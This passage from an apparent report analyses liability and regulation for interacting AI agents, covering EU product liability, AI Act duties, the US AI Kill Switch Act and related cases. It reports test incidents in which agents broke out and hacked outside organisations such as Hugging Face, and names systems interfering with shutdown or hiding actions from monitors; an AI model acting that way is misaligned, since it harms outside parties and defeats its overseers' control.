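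Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Under American law, the maker of a sound component is not normally liable just because someone else built it into a dangerous product. As Srinivasan points out, this rule assumes that someone chose the components in advance, whereas agents can choose each other as they work. Nobody assembled the three agents in the building into one product, so the tenant would have to find a defect in a particular agent or model.

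If the tenant proves that several companies caused the same damage, joint and several liability lets a court order any one of them to pay the full €8,000. That company can then seek contributions from the others. The tenant doesn't have to prove how much of the damage each company caused, but must still prove that each one helped cause it. Many American states have restricted this rule, so a tenant there might not recover the share of a company that cannot pay.

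| Claim | What the tenant must prove | Most important record | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the landlord | The landlord set up its agent carelessly, and the agent turned off the heating | Commands sent to the boiler | The claim may fail without other evidence of who sent the command |
| Negligence by the other two owners | The note was careless, and the landlord's agent relied on it | Notes the landlord's agent read | The claim probably fails |
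| Agency | The agent acted for this owner | A link between the agent and its owner | The tenant has nobody to sue for that agent's actions |
| Product liability | A defect in an agent or model caused the damage | The model's inputs and outputs | The claim usually fails, unless the law presumes a defect |
| Joint and several liability | Each company contributed to the same damage | The records for each separate claim | Only the companies with a proven part have to pay |

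### The EU Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes it easier to win a claim when the company holds the evidence. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the previous rules.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

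Companies therefore have less to gain by withholding a log. But the disclosure duty covers only evidence the company has, so a company that never recorded what its agent read has nothing to disclose. The tenant might then have to rely on the rule about technical complexity, and would still need some evidence that a defect was likely.

When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it. In a group of agents, this means the landlord's agent could be defective because it acts on any note on the board, even if it works perfectly when tested alone.

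The directive applies to manufacturers, including companies that develop a product for their own use. A model company can also be liable if its model made the finished agent defective. If several companies are liable, each can be required to pay the full amount. But the directive does not cover a company that only uses an agent someone else made. If the landlord had subscribed to a finished agent, the tenant could sue its maker under the directive but would have to sue the landlord for ordinary negligence. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made evidence easier to obtain in negligence claims too.

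Only individuals can claim under the Product Liability Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use for work. The tenant could claim for damage to belongings. The shop whose agents overspent on kettles could not claim, because it is a company and lost only money. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect the developers of agents such as OpenClaw.

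### The EU AI Act's duties on logs and oversight

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee their operation effectively. This includes giving people a way to stop the system safely, such as a stop button (Article 14(4)).

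Deployers must monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months, report risks and incidents, and assign competent people to oversee it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It gives delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows which other rules have already taken effect:

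| Duty | Who bears it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited uses of AI | Providers and deployers | In force |
| Document general-purpose models and, for the most capable, assess risks and report serious incidents | Model providers | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI | Mainly providers | In force since August 2026 |
| Build logging into high-risk systems | Providers | Postponed |
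| Make high-risk systems possible to oversee and stop | Providers | Postponed |
| Oversee high-risk systems and keep their logs | Deployers | Postponed |

The postponed duties will fit groups of agents poorly even after they take effect, because they apply to each system separately. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so the landlord would not have to keep the energy supplier's logs and might not have to keep the contents of a shared board that someone else ran. A stop button for the landlord's agent would not stop the other two agents.

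The heating agent probably would not count as high-risk. Under the Omnibus, software meant only to improve efficiency or convenience does not perform a safety function. The logging and oversight duties might therefore not cover the tenant's loss.

Supervision is also divided between the Commission's AI Office, which supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and national authorities, which supervise most others. The three owners in the example could answer to authorities in different countries, and the two model companies to the AI Office. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, demand access and order a company to keep its data, which could preserve evidence the company would otherwise delete. It can enforce such demands with daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

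### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore penalise a company that refuses access, whereas METR had to negotiate with OpenAI over what it could see.

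*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings. In December, a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

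The Commission has asked for more detail about the breaches and asked whether they affected EU-based organisations. Its inquiry covers the attack on Hugging Face and tests in which a Claude model reached the internet and attacked three organisations.

Constantin (2026) also reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it was running an internal test and never intended its agents to reach the outside world. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

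The Commission's case may be stronger for some of OpenAI's agents than for others, because most of those in the attack ran on an unreleased research model but some ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. If the exemption covers the whole incident, a company could lose control of a large group of unreleased agents without breaching the Act. Other laws, including those on negligence and computer crime, could still apply.

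### The US AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no general law requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their models. In June 2026 the government instead used export controls to restrict foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls later that month.

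Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, on 23 July. The text on Lieu's website, dated 13 July, has these main provisions:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Which AI systems does it cover? | Those developed with computing power worth more than $100 million |
| Which companies? | Those that operate such a system, offer it to others online and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
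| What must they be able to do? | Stop the model's output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down |
| Who can order a shutdown? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What are the penalties? | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order |

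The Secretary could give an order only after deciding that a serious incident had occurred. Examples include a system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage without its developer intending it. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, and report incidents within 15 days.

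Once the company confirmed that it had obeyed, the department would have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's data. The bill does not expressly require a surprise test before an emergency, though such a test would reveal a broken switch while there was still time to repair it.

The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test. Yet Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the attack as a reason for the bill. The mismatch may be because the text is dated three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The department could argue that the agents had left the test once they attacked an outside company, but the bill should say so clearly.

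The bill would reach a group of small agents only indirectly. If a thousand small businesses each ran an agent on a covered model, none of them would meet the revenue threshold, but the model's provider might have to suspend all their accounts. The power to suspend a "use pattern" could help, because the department could target agents using the same message board. In the tenant's building, the department would have to order two model companies to act. The bill would not apply if each agent ran on a model that cost less than $100 million to develop, no matter how many agents there were or how much harm they caused together.

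Downloaded models are an even larger gap. The bill covers companies that offer models through an online interface, a hosted service or something similar. A large company that hosted a downloaded model for paying customers could qualify, but a person running one at home would not. When it updated the definitions, the department would have to consider how developers release model weights, so it could widen the coverage. Developers would still have no way to stop downloaded copies. In an August interview on his website, Lieu argued for the bill by pointing to hacks by "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not offer them for download.

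The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. A separate Senate proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, also stalled in September, when the Senate blocked an attempt to advance it without a full vote (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Other senators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and require AI companies to take reasonable care. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), so it could affect California's AB 316.

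### Singapore's guidance for deployers

Singapore published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make people accountable for it, add technical controls and help users handle it responsibly. It also recommends testing interacting agents together as well as separately, and giving each agent an identity that others can trace to a responsible person or department.

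A joint test that simulated a freezing night might have exposed the problem in the tenant's building. But the landlord has no right to test the energy supplier's agent, so all three owners would have to cooperate. The framework contains no penalties for refusing, but it could still matter in a negligence case, because a court might treat widely accepted guidance as evidence of what a careful company would do.

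### Two cases about software without an operator

Courts have already dealt with people who claimed that nobody controlled their software. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives trading, sued Ooki DAO, a group whose members held tokens that let them vote on how to run a blockchain trading platform. The founders had transferred control to the group in 2021 and suggested that this would protect the platform from regulators.

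The CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the platform's help chat and online forum. A federal judge in California accepted this method and ruled that the CFTC could sue the group as an unincorporated association. Nobody appeared in court to defend the group. In June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

*CFTC v. Ooki DAO* shows that people do not necessarily escape the law by running a business through group votes instead of a company. Its reasoning could apply to agents such as Spore.fun's, where token holders vote on the purpose of an agent's successors. It would be harder to apply to the three owners in the tenant's building, who never agreed to run anything together. The agents could not form an association because the law does not recognise them as persons. The ruling is a weak precedent because the group did not contest the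 case, and the court penalised the group without deciding whether individual voters had to pay.

The second case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), concerned Tornado Cash, blockchain software that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The US Treasury had sanctioned it after North Korean hackers used it to launder money. The developers had made some of its programs permanently unchangeable, and nobody could stop others from using them. A federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction these programs, because the relevant law covered only property and nobody could own the programs. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

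This decision interpreted one sanctions statute and does not exempt autonomous agents from the law. It did not decide whether the people who made or used Tornado Cash were liable for harm. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted one of its developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

Most agents also differ from the unchangeable programs because they depend on computers, models and money that somebody can usually withdraw. The decision would be more relevant if agents used a message board stored permanently on a blockchain. The board might have no owner whom a government could order to close it, but the government could still order people to disconnect their agents from it.

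### Making deployers pay regardless of fault

Lawmakers could make deployers pay for any harm their agents cause, even if they took care. An injured person would then have to show whose agent caused the harm, but not what the deployer did wrong. This would largely avoid the dispute over the responsibility gap, because paying compensation need not imply blame.

Strict liability for deployers seems fair, since the deployer chose to use the agent, benefits from it and decides what it may do. It also gives people a reason to do a risky activity less often, while negligence law only gives them a reason to take care, as the economist Steven Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A landlord who had to pay for every burst pipe might decide not to let an agent control the heating in winter. Deployers would also have more reason to keep records, because they would need them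 to recover money from other companies.

Assigning liability is difficult when a group has several deployers. Suppose a frost check would cost the landlord €50 a year and prevent a 1% annual chance of an €8,000 loss, saving €80 on average. If the law always divided the loss equally between the three owners, the check would save the landlord only about €27 a year, so the landlord would have no financial reason to pay for it. Making the landlord bear the whole loss would solve this problem, but would give the energy supplier less reason to write careful notes. The landlord could restore that incentive by recovering part of the money from the supplier, but would need records to do so.

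Srinivasan suggests that lawmakers could presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible. This would give courts a clear starting point in many systems, but not in a group without an orchestrator. Lawmakers could instead presume that the owner of the agent that took the final harmful action is responsible, and let that owner seek contributions from the other agents' owners. In the tenant's building, that would be the landlord, who could most easily have added the frost check. This approach would work less well if an attacker had deceived the final agent, or if hundreds of agents had each played a small part.

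Small deployers may also have to pay for faults they cannot find. The landlord cannot inspect the model behind its agent, and a model company may be better able to prevent some failures. Insurance could spread the cost, but insurers would need to know how often groups of agents fail, and there is little data outside the laboratory. High premiums could also discourage people from using agents that are useful and low-risk.

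A duty to pay does not help if the deployer is anonymous or has no money. Lawmakers could require marketplaces to refuse agents that have neither insurance nor a deposit, but an open network may have nobody to check for either.
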